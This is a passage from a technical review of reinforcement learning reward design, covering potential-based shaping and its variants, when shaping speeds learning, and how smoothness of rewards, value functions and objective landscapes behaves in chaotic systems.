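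The alternative they propose, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns a separate value function from the advice and adds it to its ordinary Q-values when choosing an action, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. Once the weight is 0, the advice can't affect the result. With PIES, agents learned the best behaviour despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice, on a 20 × 20 grid and in balancing a pole on a cart. However, in the small grid the researchers faded bad advice out over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, which a designer couldn't do without knowing how good the advice is.

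### Bonuses for exploring

Many current algorithms give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, a technique called intrinsic motivation. This bonus depends on everything the agent has seen so far, so it isn't a difference of state potentials and can change the best policy. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for surprise stays in front of a television showing random images.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) generalised the theorem to cover these bonuses. The potentials may depend on anything, provided the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ, where N is the last step, doesn't depend on the action at time t. The paper's method, PBIM, adds each bonus to the reward as it arises and subtracts them all on the last step. It requires that no bonus depend on the agent's later actions.

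Subtracting the bonuses at the end of a run works in small grid tasks but fails in long ones, because the penalty must be larger to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, bonuses worth a total of 1 at the start of the run require a penalty of about 23,000 at the end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are very rare, and the agent never scored. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better, but still less well than leaving the bonus uncorrected. PIES did well at first and then declined as the bonus faded out.

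The paper's own method, ADOPS, adjusts the bonus instead of taking it back. It uses separate critics for the game's reward and the bonus, and changes the bonus only when they disagree about an action. If the action is worse than the current policy by the game's reward alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is also worse overall. If the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good overall. The resulting rewards can preserve the best policies without being potential-based, even in the extended sense, which bears out the warning about the converse. All versions of ADOPS beat the earlier corrections, and one that phases the correction in during training also beat the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). The proof assumes accurate value functions and an algorithm that never settles on a policy when a small change would clearly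 improve it. Critics are often very inaccurate early in training, which is presumably why phasing the correction in helped.

Bahrpeyma also describes a weaker guarantee from 2025, for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, the agent's policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best one. This is because the potential must eventually level off, after which the agent gains very little by pushing it higher.

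### The same effect without extra rewards

In tabular Q-learning, where the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, adding a fixed potential Φ(s) to the initial estimates is a simpler way to get the effect of shaping with that potential. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, given the same experience, a learner initialized this way makes the same updates as one that starts from the original estimates and receives the shaping rewards.

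One step on the line illustrates the proof. Let Φ(s) = s and α = 0.5, and let the robot move from 5 to 6. The shaped learner starts with estimates of 0 and receives 0.99 × 6 − 5 = 0.94, so its estimate for moving right rises from 0 to 0.47. The other learner's estimate for that move starts at 5. It receives no reward, but its estimate for the next state is 6, so its target is 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 and its estimate rises to 5.47. Both estimates rise by 0.47, so they still differ by 5. Every later step also changes both learners' estimates by the same amount.

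The two learners also behave the same way if their choice of action depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state. This holds if they always take the action with the highest Q-value, if they do so with occasional random moves, or if they use the common softmax rule, which makes actions with higher Q-values more likely. Wiewiora concludes that with a finite table of states, the designer should set the initial Q-values instead of adding shaping rewards.

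The equivalence fails for rules that depend on the absolute size of the estimates and for potentials that change over time. It also isn't guaranteed for neural networks, because an update for one state changes the estimates for others and there is no table to fill in beforehand. Adding the same constant to every potential shouldn't matter in theory, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which it measurably improved learning with neural networks. Shaping rewards are therefore still useful for neural networks, because they supply a first guess at the values that the network can't easily start with.

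### Other harmless changes

Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the 1999 result to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Their catalogue sorts changes by how much they leave intact:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking of all policies, as potential-based shaping does.
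- Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action has no effect on Q if the average stays the same. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, paying 10 for A and nothing for B is as good as paying 5 for either. This stops being true when the probabilities change.
- Rewards for transitions that never occur can take any value.
- The largest class keeps the same actions optimal in every state and preserves nothing else. Paying 1 for an optimal action and 0 for any other belongs here. It may scramble the order of all the other policies, and the designer has to know the solution in order to write it.

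Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so it leaves the best behaviour unchanged in a task that never ends. In a task that does end, this guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end, but the constant potential is not. This is why adding +1 per step made never arriving the best behaviour for the line robot.

Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, so observed behaviour can't fully determine the reward behind it. Comparing two reward functions number by number is also misleading. The original line reward and its potential-shaped version differ at almost every step, yet policies rank in the same order under both.

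EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, deals with this by removing the shaping before it compares. It first replaces each reward R with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states drawn at random from one fixed distribution, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. If R contains a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the average contains the same term with the opposite sign, so any potential disappears. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which removes differences of scale, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive rescaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

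A small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. On the line, the potential-shaped reward is correctly at distance 0 from the original. But the reward with the +1 bonus leads to completely different behaviour, and its distance is still less than 0.1 if every combination of position, action and next position counts equally. EPIC compares rewards one transition at a time, where the bonus is small next to the 10 for reaching the goal, but the robot can collect the bonus forever. EPIC also gives weight to impossible jumps, such as from 0 straight to 10, and treats two rewards as different even when each action in each position has the same average reward under both and only the split between outcomes differs. Later distances, including DARD and STARC, reduce such errors by using the transition probabilities, so unlike EPIC they need a model of the environment.

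## When do added rewards make learning faster?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee doesn't cover how long the agent takes to find it. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's estimate of progress as the potential. They note that a poor potential can only slow learning, but they don't address whether a good one speeds it up, which they leave for later work.

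Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning severely. Because shaping is equivalent to setting initial Q-values, such a potential can start these values too low, and an agent may then need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal even once. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a method for keeping agents safe while they learn, reports a milder case. A potential computed automatically from shortest paths in a finite automaton made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal policy, while another potential-based scheme made learning more stable and led to the best policy.

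### What a good potential can save

Ng and colleagues suggested using V\*, the value function of the best policy, as a potential. With this potential, the shaped reward at position 5 on the robot's line is exactly 0 for stepping right, about −0.10 for staying put and about −0.19 for stepping left. The robot can therefore tell its moves apart long before it first reaches the goal.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much shaping speeds up value iteration, a planning method that updates every state's value in repeated sweeps. Each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. Suppose the true values go up to 10, the estimates start at zero, and the potential is always within 1 of the true value. Shaping then cuts the starting error from 10 to 1, which saves about 229 sweeps at γ = 0.99.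 Canonaco and colleagues add that this saves computation, whereas most reinforcement learning is limited by experience.

Policy-gradient methods gain less from shaping. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in a state, and many of these methods already subtract a baseline in the same way to make their updates less noisy. Canonaco and colleagues prove that shaping and subtracting a baseline are equivalent, so a potential close to the true values should reduce the noise. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove that shaping leaves the average update unchanged when the method uses complete returns, and that it can make individual updates noisier.

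### Ruling out parts of the search

An agent that knows nothing about a task may have to visit every state before it finds the best policy. Bahrpeyma describes an early analysis of how shaping helps, in which Laud and DeJong (2003) defined the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When the reward horizon is short, learning time is polynomial in the size of a critical region, which may be much smaller than the whole task.

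Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (a different Gupta), analysed how much an agent can skip if it starts with a rough estimate Ṽ of the optimal values, where

Ṽ(s) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ β·Ṽ(s)

for every state. With β = 1.5, for example, the true value may exceed the estimate by up to half. The main theorem needs only the second inequality. It also assumes a finite set of states, runs of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1.

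Their algorithm modifies UCBVI, an existing method that learns the transition probabilities by counting and gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The modified version scales this bonus by Ṽ rather than adding Ṽ to the reward, so after N tries the bonus is roughly proportional to βṼ/√N. It also caps the estimated value of each state s at βṼ(s).

This cap lets the agent give up on bad actions early. Suppose the best action in some state is worth 10, and two others lead to states worth 4 and 8, with no immediate reward. With β = 1.5, the caps on those two states are at most 6 and 12. The agent can dismiss the action leading to the state worth 4 after a few tries, because even its most optimistic value is below 10, but it may have to explore the other one further. Rough guidance can therefore rule out clearly bad actions even when it can't separate actions that are close in value. The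 agent also stops exploring states it can reach only through dismissed actions.

Gupta and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total return the agent loses over T runs by not following the best policy from the start. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term of their bound is

H · βṼ_max · √(S_left · A · T),

where Ṽ_max is the largest estimate, A is the number of actions and S_left is the number of states that the estimate fails to rule out. A second term grows only with the logarithm of T. The corresponding bound for an unguided agent counts all the states and has H² in place of H·βṼ_max. By the main term, ruling out half the states halves the number of runs needed to bring the average regret down to a given level.

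The experiments used three small mazes, with Ṽ made by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors. The full algorithm generally had the lowest regret, and the cap contributed more than the scaled bonus. The improvement was largest in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and the goal was at one end, because the agent could ignore the other half. It was much smaller when the agent started at one end and had only one way to go. Very large values of β made performance worse, particularly in the corridors.

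These results support the idea that guidance helps by reducing how much the agent has to explore. They are weaker evidence about ordinary reward shaping, because the algorithm uses the guidance differently and the experiments derived it from the solution. In *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, Reboul and Halconruy (2025) drop the assumption that a good estimate is available. They learn separate upper and lower bounds on V\* from earlier data, and their regret bound improves as the gap narrows. In small simulated tasks, their method had much less regret than UCBVI. However, the earlier data must cover every state, which is difficult in large tasks.

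Data from earlier behaviour can also produce a harmful potential. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a walking robot whose optimal value at the start is 5.0 if it is unstable and 5.5 if it is stable. With these values as the potential, regaining balance adds a reward of 0.5. The designer might instead estimate the values from recordings of demonstrators who could sense which step size was needed, although the recordings don't include that information. Data from a skilled demonstrator give 10 for both states, so regaining balance adds no reward. Data from an unskilled demonstrator give −23 for the unstable state and −42 for the stable one, so regaining balance adds a penalty of 19.

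More data of the same kind would not correct this, because it would lack the same information. Li and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on V\* by assuming the best possible outcome whenever the demonstrator took an action other than the one in question. When they have several sets of recordings, they use the lowest bound. They prove that a learner using this bound as its shaping potential can have a better regret bound than one without shaping. They describe this as the first such result for potential-based shaping in an algorithm that explores without modelling the transitions.

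### Why the ideal potential can fail

Even V\* may not help if it doesn't suit the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 25 × 25 grid with V\* as the potential. When all Q-values started at −1 or at 1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to perform steadily, because the correct actions kept a value of 0, the same as actions it had never tried. Starting just below zero solved the problem. (The paper prints this starting value as 0.01, but its explanation only works for a negative number.)

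The first update shows why the starting value matters. If every Q-value is still at Q_init, Q-learning shifts the estimate for the chosen action towards R′ + γ·Q_init, where R′ is the shaped reward. The estimate therefore rises if

R′ > (1 − γ)·Q_init

and falls if R′ is smaller. Ideally it would rise after a good move and fall after a bad one.

On the line, with γ = 0.99 and Q_init = 1, the threshold is 0.01. The correct move earns 0, which is below the threshold, so its estimate falls and the robot switches to untried moves. With Q_init = −20, the threshold is −0.2. At position 5, even stepping left earns −0.19, so the estimate for any move rises when the robot tries it. The robot therefore tends to repeat whichever move it tried first and finds better ones only through occasional random moves.

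Choosing better initial Q-values is difficult with a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except those where a run ends adds exactly b to the reward for each ordinary step. If such steps normally pay r, the designer can choose

b = (1 − γ)·Q_init − r.

Both r and Q_init then cancel out of the condition, so the first estimate for an action rises exactly when the original shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is positive.

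They tested this on a grid with starting Q-values of −1, 0 and 1, using a potential based on the distance to the goal. With a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when b matched the starting value. With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift also worked best, but some of the five training runs failed completely. Here γ was 0.95, so for Q-values starting at 0 the shift lowers every potential by 20. The potential has to return to zero when an episode ends, which adds 20 to the reward for the last step, even if the episode ended because it reached its time limit. Some agents kept going back to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

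The shift b also mattered in deep learning. Müller and Kudenko tested it on two standard control tasks using DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. The untrained networks' Q-values mostly lay between −1 and 1, which at γ = 0.99 changes the ideal b by at most 0.01, so the ideal b depended far more on the reward per step. In Cart Pole, the agent gets +1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, and the formula predicts an ideal b of about −1. Shaping with b at or below zero beat no shaping, while positive values led to almost complete failure. In Mountain Car, a car must build up speed to climb a hill and gets −1 per step, so the formula predicts about 1. The agent solved this task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and it did best with b = 1.

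This approach makes the agent follow its potential early in learning, which is sensible if the potential is good. In the grid, the potential was a perfect guide. Sowerby and colleagues' step penalty instead encouraged exploration by making untried actions look attractive. An agent with an unreliable potential may still need such exploration.

### The wrong signals in a smooth potential

Matching the shift to the rewards and initial Q-values doesn't make every shaping reward point the right way. Suppose a move raises a positive potential from Φ to Φ + δ. Its shaping reward is

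γ(Φ + δ) − Φ = γδ − (1 − γ)Φ,

which is negative whenever

δ < ((1 − γ)/γ)·Φ.

For γ = 0.99 and a current potential of Φ = 10, the added reward is positive only if a move raises the potential by more than about 0.101. A move that raises it by 0.05 is an improvement, but its added reward is 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05.

The term (1 − γ)Φ penalizes each step spent at a high potential. The designer can't simply remove it, because it also stops the line robot from gaining reward by walking to position 9 and staying there. A continuous potential changes only slightly when the state changes slightly, so some real improvements will be too small to outweigh the penalty. This is likely to be common in robots that act many times a second, since each action changes little. A potential that rises in jumps could make every rise large enough, but it would give no guidance between jumps.

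With negative potentials the error is reversed, and small setbacks earn a positive reward. At Φ = −10, slipping back by 0.05 earns about 0.05. A constant shift can cancel the charge at one level of the potential, but not at all levels. The range of wrongly penalised improvements grows with Φ, so for a positive potential the problem is worst near the goal. (Müller and Kudenko's text says the opposite, but their inequality implies this.)

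The error affects the sign of the reward more than the comparison between moves. At Φ = 10, standing still earns −0.10 and the small improvement earns −0.05, so an agent that has tried both will still prefer to improve. But if its Q-values start at zero, the improvement at first looks worse than every untried action, and the agent wastes time trying them.

To reduce the problem, Müller and Kudenko replace the potential Φ with B^Φ, where B is greater than 1. A gain of δ in Φ then earns a positive reward whenever B^δ > 1/γ, whatever the current level of Φ. On a 25 × 25 grid with γ = 0.95 and a Φ that rises evenly from 0 to 1, each correct step adds 1/48, or about 0.021. The plain potential penalises correct steps from 28 steps before the goal. With B = 32, which they used in their experiments, gains above about 0.015 earn a positive reward, while smaller ones are still penalised. Every correct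 step on this grid therefore earns a positive reward except the last, where the potential returns to zero.

### Small targets and long delays

A designer may add rewards because few actions earn the original one, or because it arrives late. In Vastola and Rajan's model of an agent pursuing a target, having few rewarded actions is a much worse problem than delay, and their formulas quantify its effect. The reward for stopping at distance x from the target is proportional to e^(−κx²/2), minus a small penalty for effort. The rewarded region has a radius of about 1/√κ, so raising κ from 1 to 100 shrinks the radius from about 1 to 0.1.

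Random variation in the agent's movements makes the target effectively wider, because the agent sometimes hits it even when its average aim is off. Let d be the initial error in its average stopping point, measured in these effective radii. When d is large, learning time grows roughly as

e^(d²/2)/d².

According to the exact formula, an agent that starts four radii away takes about 46 times as long to come within a tenth of a radius as one that starts two radii away. An agent that starts six radii away takes about 8,700 times as long as one that starts four radii away. The time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, partly because each dimension adds to the typical initial error.

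Delay does little harm in the model because the main reward depends only on the sum of the movements, however many there are. The agent first learns to reach the target and then straightens its path to save effort. Straightening the path takes extra time, but its rate doesn't depend on the number of steps either. The model suggests that widening a narrow target is more useful than dividing the task into fewer steps.

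Vastola and Rajan found two ways to keep learning time from growing exponentially with the agent's initial error. One is for the agent to explore widely while its aim is poor and less as it improves. Learning time then grows only with the cube of the initial error, although it still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The other is to change the target's position between runs and show the agent features that predict it. The agent then has more to learn but may learn faster, because training at first pushes its response to the features away from the correct one. This scatters its stopping points, and some of them land on the target. The effect requires features that vary a great deal.

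The model's simplifications probably make delay look less harmful than it is. The agent cannot react during a run, its policy is linear, and each time step has its own parameters. The analysis also follows the average update, which leaves out the random noise of real training. That noise is much of why late rewards are hard to learn from, since an agent that took a hundred actions has to work out from a limited number of runs which of them helped.

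## Does a smooth reward give a smooth learning problem?

A smooth reward doesn't guarantee that small changes in behaviour will cause only small changes in return, though designers often smooth rewards in that hope. The return is the sum of many rewards, and if each step magnifies small differences, two runs that start almost alike can drift far apart and end with very different returns.

### Kinds of smoothness

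Suppose a robot can stand anywhere on a line from 0 to 10 and should reach a target at 5. Let d be its distance from the target. Simple rewards illustrate the main definitions:

- A continuous reward has no jumps. A reward of 10 within 0.5 of the target and 0 elsewhere is not continuous, because at the edge of the target zone the smallest movement changes it by 10.
- A reward r is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant K with |r(x) − r(y)| ≤ K·|x − y| for all positions x and y. The reward −d qualifies with K = 1. The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant.
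- A reward is Hölder continuous with exponent β, where β is at most 1, if |r(x) − r(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^β for some constant C. The reward −√d has exponent 1/2. It isn't Lipschitz, because moving 0.0001 away from the target costs 0.01, a hundred times the distance, and the ratio grows without limit for smaller moves.
- A differentiable reward has a definite slope at every point. The reward −d² is differentiable, but −d is not, because its slope flips from 1 to −1 at the target.

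A differentiable reward can still be very steep. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) uses the reward −0.01 + 10·e^(−d²/2ε²), a smooth peak of width ε around the goal, for agents that swim through chaotic currents. With ε = 0.1, the reward's steepest slope is about 61, and at a distance of 1 from the goal it is practically flat.

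The effect of smoothness also depends on which function is smooth. A reward may be smooth in the state but not in the action, as when a robot receives a fixed penalty whenever its motor runs. The value function has its own smoothness, which affects how easily a critic can learn it. Policy-gradient methods perform gradient ascent on the objective landscape, which is the expected return as a function of the policy's parameters.

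A jump in the reward doesn't always produce a jump in the landscape. On the original line with whole-numbered positions, suppose the robot at position 9 steps right with probability p and otherwise stays. Its expected return is 10p/(0.01 + 0.99p), a smooth function of p, although the reward jumps from 0 to 10. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) note in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that the landscape is smooth in tasks with finitely many states. It may not be smooth when states are continuous.

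### How small differences add up

Let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states when the robot follows its policy. Start two runs a distance δ apart. After t steps they are at most L^t·δ apart. If the reward has Lipschitz constant L_r, their rewards at that step differ by at most L_r·L^t·δ. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ L_r·δ·[1 + γL + (γL)² + …] = L_r·δ/(1 − γL),

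as long as γL is below 1. The value function is then Lipschitz with constant L_r/(1 − γL). For γ = 0.9 and L = 1.05, this is about 18·L_r, so the value function may be 18 times as steep as the reward. With γ = 0.99 and the same L, γL is about 1.04 and the sum has no limit.

Both constants depend on the policy as well as the environment, since a policy that switches abruptly between actions can send neighbouring states in different directions. The optimal policy often switches abruptly, but Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same bound for the optimal values, using how much each fixed action stretches distances. The proof works because the maximum of several functions is never steeper than the steepest of them. Chaudhary and Ravindran (2021), in *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies*, extended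 the result to continuous actions, provided the reward and the transitions are also Lipschitz in the action.

This kind of argument also works for some rewards that aren't Lipschitz. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the transitions, Hölder continuous rewards give Hölder continuous optimal values. In the derivation above, a reward with Hölder exponent β replaces γL with γL^β, which is smaller when L is above 1. The reward −√d has exponent 1/2, so its value function does too whenever γ√L is below 1.

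### When runs separate faster than rewards fade

Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains of the guarantee when γL is above 1. They assume a Lipschitz reward and a bounded state space, so two runs can never be further apart than its width D. Runs that start δ apart may reach that distance after about T = ln(D/δ)/ln L steps. From then on their rewards may have nothing to do with each other, but discounting has reduced the weight of those rewards to

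γ^T = (δ/D)^β, where β = ln(1/γ)/ln L.

The steps before T add a difference of the same order, so the value function is Hölder continuous with exponent β, but the argument no longer shows that it is Lipschitz. The table gives the guarantee for several values of L.

| Stretch per step, L | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Lipschitz, constant 6.9·L_r | Lipschitz, constant 16.8·L_r |
| 1 | Lipschitz, constant 10·L_r | Lipschitz, constant 100·L_r |
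| 1.05 | Lipschitz, constant 18·L_r | Hölder, exponent 0.21 |
| 1.2 | Hölder, exponent 0.58 | Hölder, exponent 0.055 |

An exponent of 0.055 gives a very weak guarantee. Two states must be about 290,000 times closer together to halve the largest possible difference in their values, compared with 3.3 times closer for an exponent of 0.58.

These are worst cases, but very simple systems come close to them. In one of Harder and Peitz's examples, the state x lies between 0 and 1, each step replaces it by x^L, and the reward is x. With L = 1.5 and γ = 0.99, the value at x = 1 is 100, because the state stays there forever. At x = 0.999 the value is only about 15, because the state soon falls towards 0. The system has an unstable resting point at x = 1, but it isn't chaotic.

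Chaotic systems have this sensitivity almost everywhere. In the logistic map, each step replaces x by 4x(1 − x). Runs that start at 0.300 and 0.301 reach about 0.45 and 0.72 after eight steps. Harder and Peitz give this system the smooth reward r(x) = x. They cite a 1983 result by Yamaguti and Hata that the value function has no slope at any point for any γ from 1/2 up to 1. Its graph never looks straight, even at high magnification, because starting two runs closer together only delays their separation.

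A single step of the logistic map can stretch a small difference by a factor of up to 4, but the long-run average is 2, so the roughness begins at γ = 1/2 rather than 1/4.

### Fractal landscapes

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures this long-run rate: small differences grow roughly like e^(λt). For the logistic map, λ = ln 2. Wang and colleagues studied what happens to the objective landscape when

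λ > −ln γ,

that is, when runs separate faster than discounting shrinks their rewards. At γ = 0.99, it is enough for differences to grow by slightly more than 1% per step.

They prove that, for a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment, both the value function and the objective landscape are then Hölder continuous with exponent −ln γ/λ. The proof for the landscape builds on the one for the value function. A small change in the policy's parameters slightly changes the action in every state, and the return changes by the discounted sum of what each new action gains or loses under the old policy's Q-values. Those Q-values are Hölder continuous in the action with only the weak exponent above, so the sum has the same exponent. If the landscape really is that rough, it has no gradient for a policy-gradient method to estimate.

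The Hölder exponent in these theorems is a guaranteed minimum of smoothness, so the landscape may be smoother, even though the paper calls the theorems "non-smoothness" results. A constant reward, for example, gives a flat landscape however chaotic the dynamics are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that roughness appears when the reward continues to differ between runs after they separate, as it does with a penalty on squared distance. They also give an example with an unstable resting point where the exponent can't be improved.

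They propose a test for roughness that needs only samples. They draw random policy parameters around a chosen setting, with standard deviation σ, compute the variance of the returns, and repeat this for several values of σ. If the landscape is Lipschitz, returns vary at most in proportion to σ, so their variance shrinks at least as fast as σ², and the slope of log variance against log σ is at least 2. A smaller slope indicates an exponent below 1, equal to about half the slope.

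Wang and colleagues ran the test at γ = 0.9 on randomly initialised neural-network policies for three standard tasks. For a simple pendulum, which isn't chaotic, the slope was 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the estimated exponent was about 0.43. The slope for a one-legged hopping robot was also far below 2. When they plotted the objective along an estimated gradient direction, the hopper's curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8, visibly rough at 0.9 and completely jagged at 0.99.

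The theorems concern runs that never end. Wang and colleagues point out that with a finite horizon and differentiable dynamics, the landscape is differentiable. In their experiments, they add up only the first 1,000 rewards, so the slopes they measured are evidence of roughness at the sampled scales but can't establish that no gradient exists.

In practice this exception may not help much. Rudd-Jones and colleagues show that over T steps the Lipschitz bound on the return is

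L_r·[(γL)^T − 1]/(γL − 1).

For γ = 0.99 and L = 1.2, it is about 24 times L_r after 10 steps and about 160 million times L_r after 100. If a landscape is anywhere near that steep, its gradient is accurate only in a tiny neighbourhood, and an ordinary training step will overshoot it.

### What noise does

Random disturbances can make a rough value function differentiable. Harder and Peitz add Gaussian noise ξ, with standard deviation σ, to the state before each move. If Φ(x) is the next state without noise, the new value function satisfies

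w(x) = r(x) + γ·E[w(Φ(x + ξ))].

The last term is a weighted average over nearby states, with weights that follow a bell curve centred on x. The weights change smoothly as x moves, so the average does too, even if the function being averaged does not. They prove that w is differentiable whenever the reward is bounded and differentiable. For the logistic map at γ = 0.8, noise with σ = 0.01 is enough to make w differentiable. However, the maximum slope their formula allows grows in proportion to 1/σ, so w may still be very steep when the noise is small.

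Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, give a related bound for cases where neighbouring states lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the Q-values of any policy have a Lipschitz constant of at most

L_r + γ·L_P/(1 − γ),

where L_P measures how quickly those probabilities change with the state. There is no condition on γL, because two runs whose next-state probabilities overlap may land in the same place and continue identically. For one-dimensional Gaussian noise added after each move, L_P is at most about 0.8·L/σ. With L = 1.2, σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 950, which is large but finite. Without noise there is no overlap, and the bound is infinite.

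Rudd-Jones and colleagues also argue that noise can restore smoothness in chaotic systems, but they compare next-state distributions by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Simply adding noise to the next state doesn't reduce this distance. It turns two points into two bell curves of the same shape, which are as far apart as the points were. The paper's bound improves only when noise interacts with the dynamics in some other way, so the overlap argument is more useful for ordinary added noise.

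The agent's random actions have a similar smoothing effect. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, trained the hopper to stand using Gaussian policies with standard deviations of 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. Training worked at 0.05 and 0.5. With too little noise the landscape stayed rough, and with too much the smoothed objective differed too much from the real one.

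They also describe a task that this smoothing makes harder. A small flying robot with two propellers has to give both the same thrust or it flips over. The dynamics aren't chaotic, but the best policy sits on a narrow spike in the landscape, and random actions average the spike away. When training started from the optimal policy, performance collapsed after one round of updates and never recovered. (Some algorithms smooth the reward or the critic instead, with trade-offs of their own.)

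### Ignoring the smallest scales

A function's Lipschitz constant depends on its steepest slope, even if that slope covers a tiny distance. Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, argue that this makes the constant a poor guide for reinforcement learning. In a continuous, deterministic task with a reward for reaching a goal, the optimal value function is usually a staircase, because it drops wherever the agent needs one more step to get there.

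Suppose a swimmer covers at most 0.1 per step and earns 1 at the goal, with γ = 0.99. The value is 1 within one step of the goal and 0.99 just outside that region. The function has a jump every 0.1, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite, but its overall slope is only about 0.1. Gottesman and colleagues therefore define a coarse-grained constant,

L_α = the largest value of |Q\*(x) − Q\*(x′)|/d(x, x′) for pairs at least α apart,

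where x and x′ are state-action pairs and d is the distance between them. Looking only at the best action in each state, L_α for this swimmer is about 0.2 at α = 0.1.

They tested the idea on a similar task, in which a swimmer faces a current with a small reward downstream and a larger one upstream. The learning algorithm uses an assumed Lipschitz constant to decide which actions might still be worth trying. Over 50 episodes it did best with a constant of about 1, which matched the largest coarse-grained slope. Much larger values made it explore too much, and much smaller ones often made it miss the larger reward. Adding a little noise to the swimmer's movements removed the jumps but left slopes much steeper than the overall trend.

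A designer can also bound the coarse-grained constant L_α from samples taken about α apart, whereas no number of samples can bound the ordinary constant, since a steep slope may lie between any two of them. However, L_α gives looser bounds close to states the agent has already tried, so it is most useful early in training.

Ignoring small scales is safe only if the jumps are small. If no reward is negative and the agent can always get between two states in k steps, Gottesman and colleagues' bound implies that the states' optimal values differ by at most (1 − γ^k) times the highest value in the task. With a goal reward of 10, γ = 0.99 and k = 1, the limit is 0.1. This limit doesn't apply at the edge of a cliff, where the agent can't get back. Distance can also be a poor guide to the difference in value, since two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close together but many steps apart.

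Bukharin and colleagues describe a simulated lunar lander task as largely smooth because its reward changes gradually in flight and jumps only on landing or crashing. The value function could still change sharply in mid-air, between states from which the craft can land safely and states from which it can't.

### What a designer can change through the reward

The designer directly controls L_r in the bound L_r/(1 − γL) and can lower it by replacing jumps with slopes and widening narrow peaks. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 also lowers L_r, but this doesn't help because it shrinks the differences between good and bad policies by the same factor.

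Potential-based shaping can't smooth the objective landscape, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. It can remove roughness from the value function, but only if the potential Φ is equally rough.

A new reward can smooth the landscape itself only if it changes the returns of some policies relative to others. One option is to reward something that stays similar when runs drift apart. A walking robot's legs may soon be in completely different positions in two runs, even if it travels the same distance in both. A reward for average speed should therefore be less sensitive to such differences than a reward for matching joint angles at each moment, but the designer then has to accept any gait that is fast enough.

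The rest of the roughness comes from L, γ and the length of the run. Lowering γ or shortening runs reduces it, but either change may alter which policy is best. L depends on both the environment and the policy, so training itself can reduce it. Suppose an unstable machine follows s′ = 1.2s + a. With a = 0, L is 1.2, and at γ = 0.99 the value function has no Lipschitz guarantee. The policy a = −0.5s lowers L to 0.7, which makes the value function about 3.3 times as steep as the reward, when the reward under that policy is written as a function of the state.

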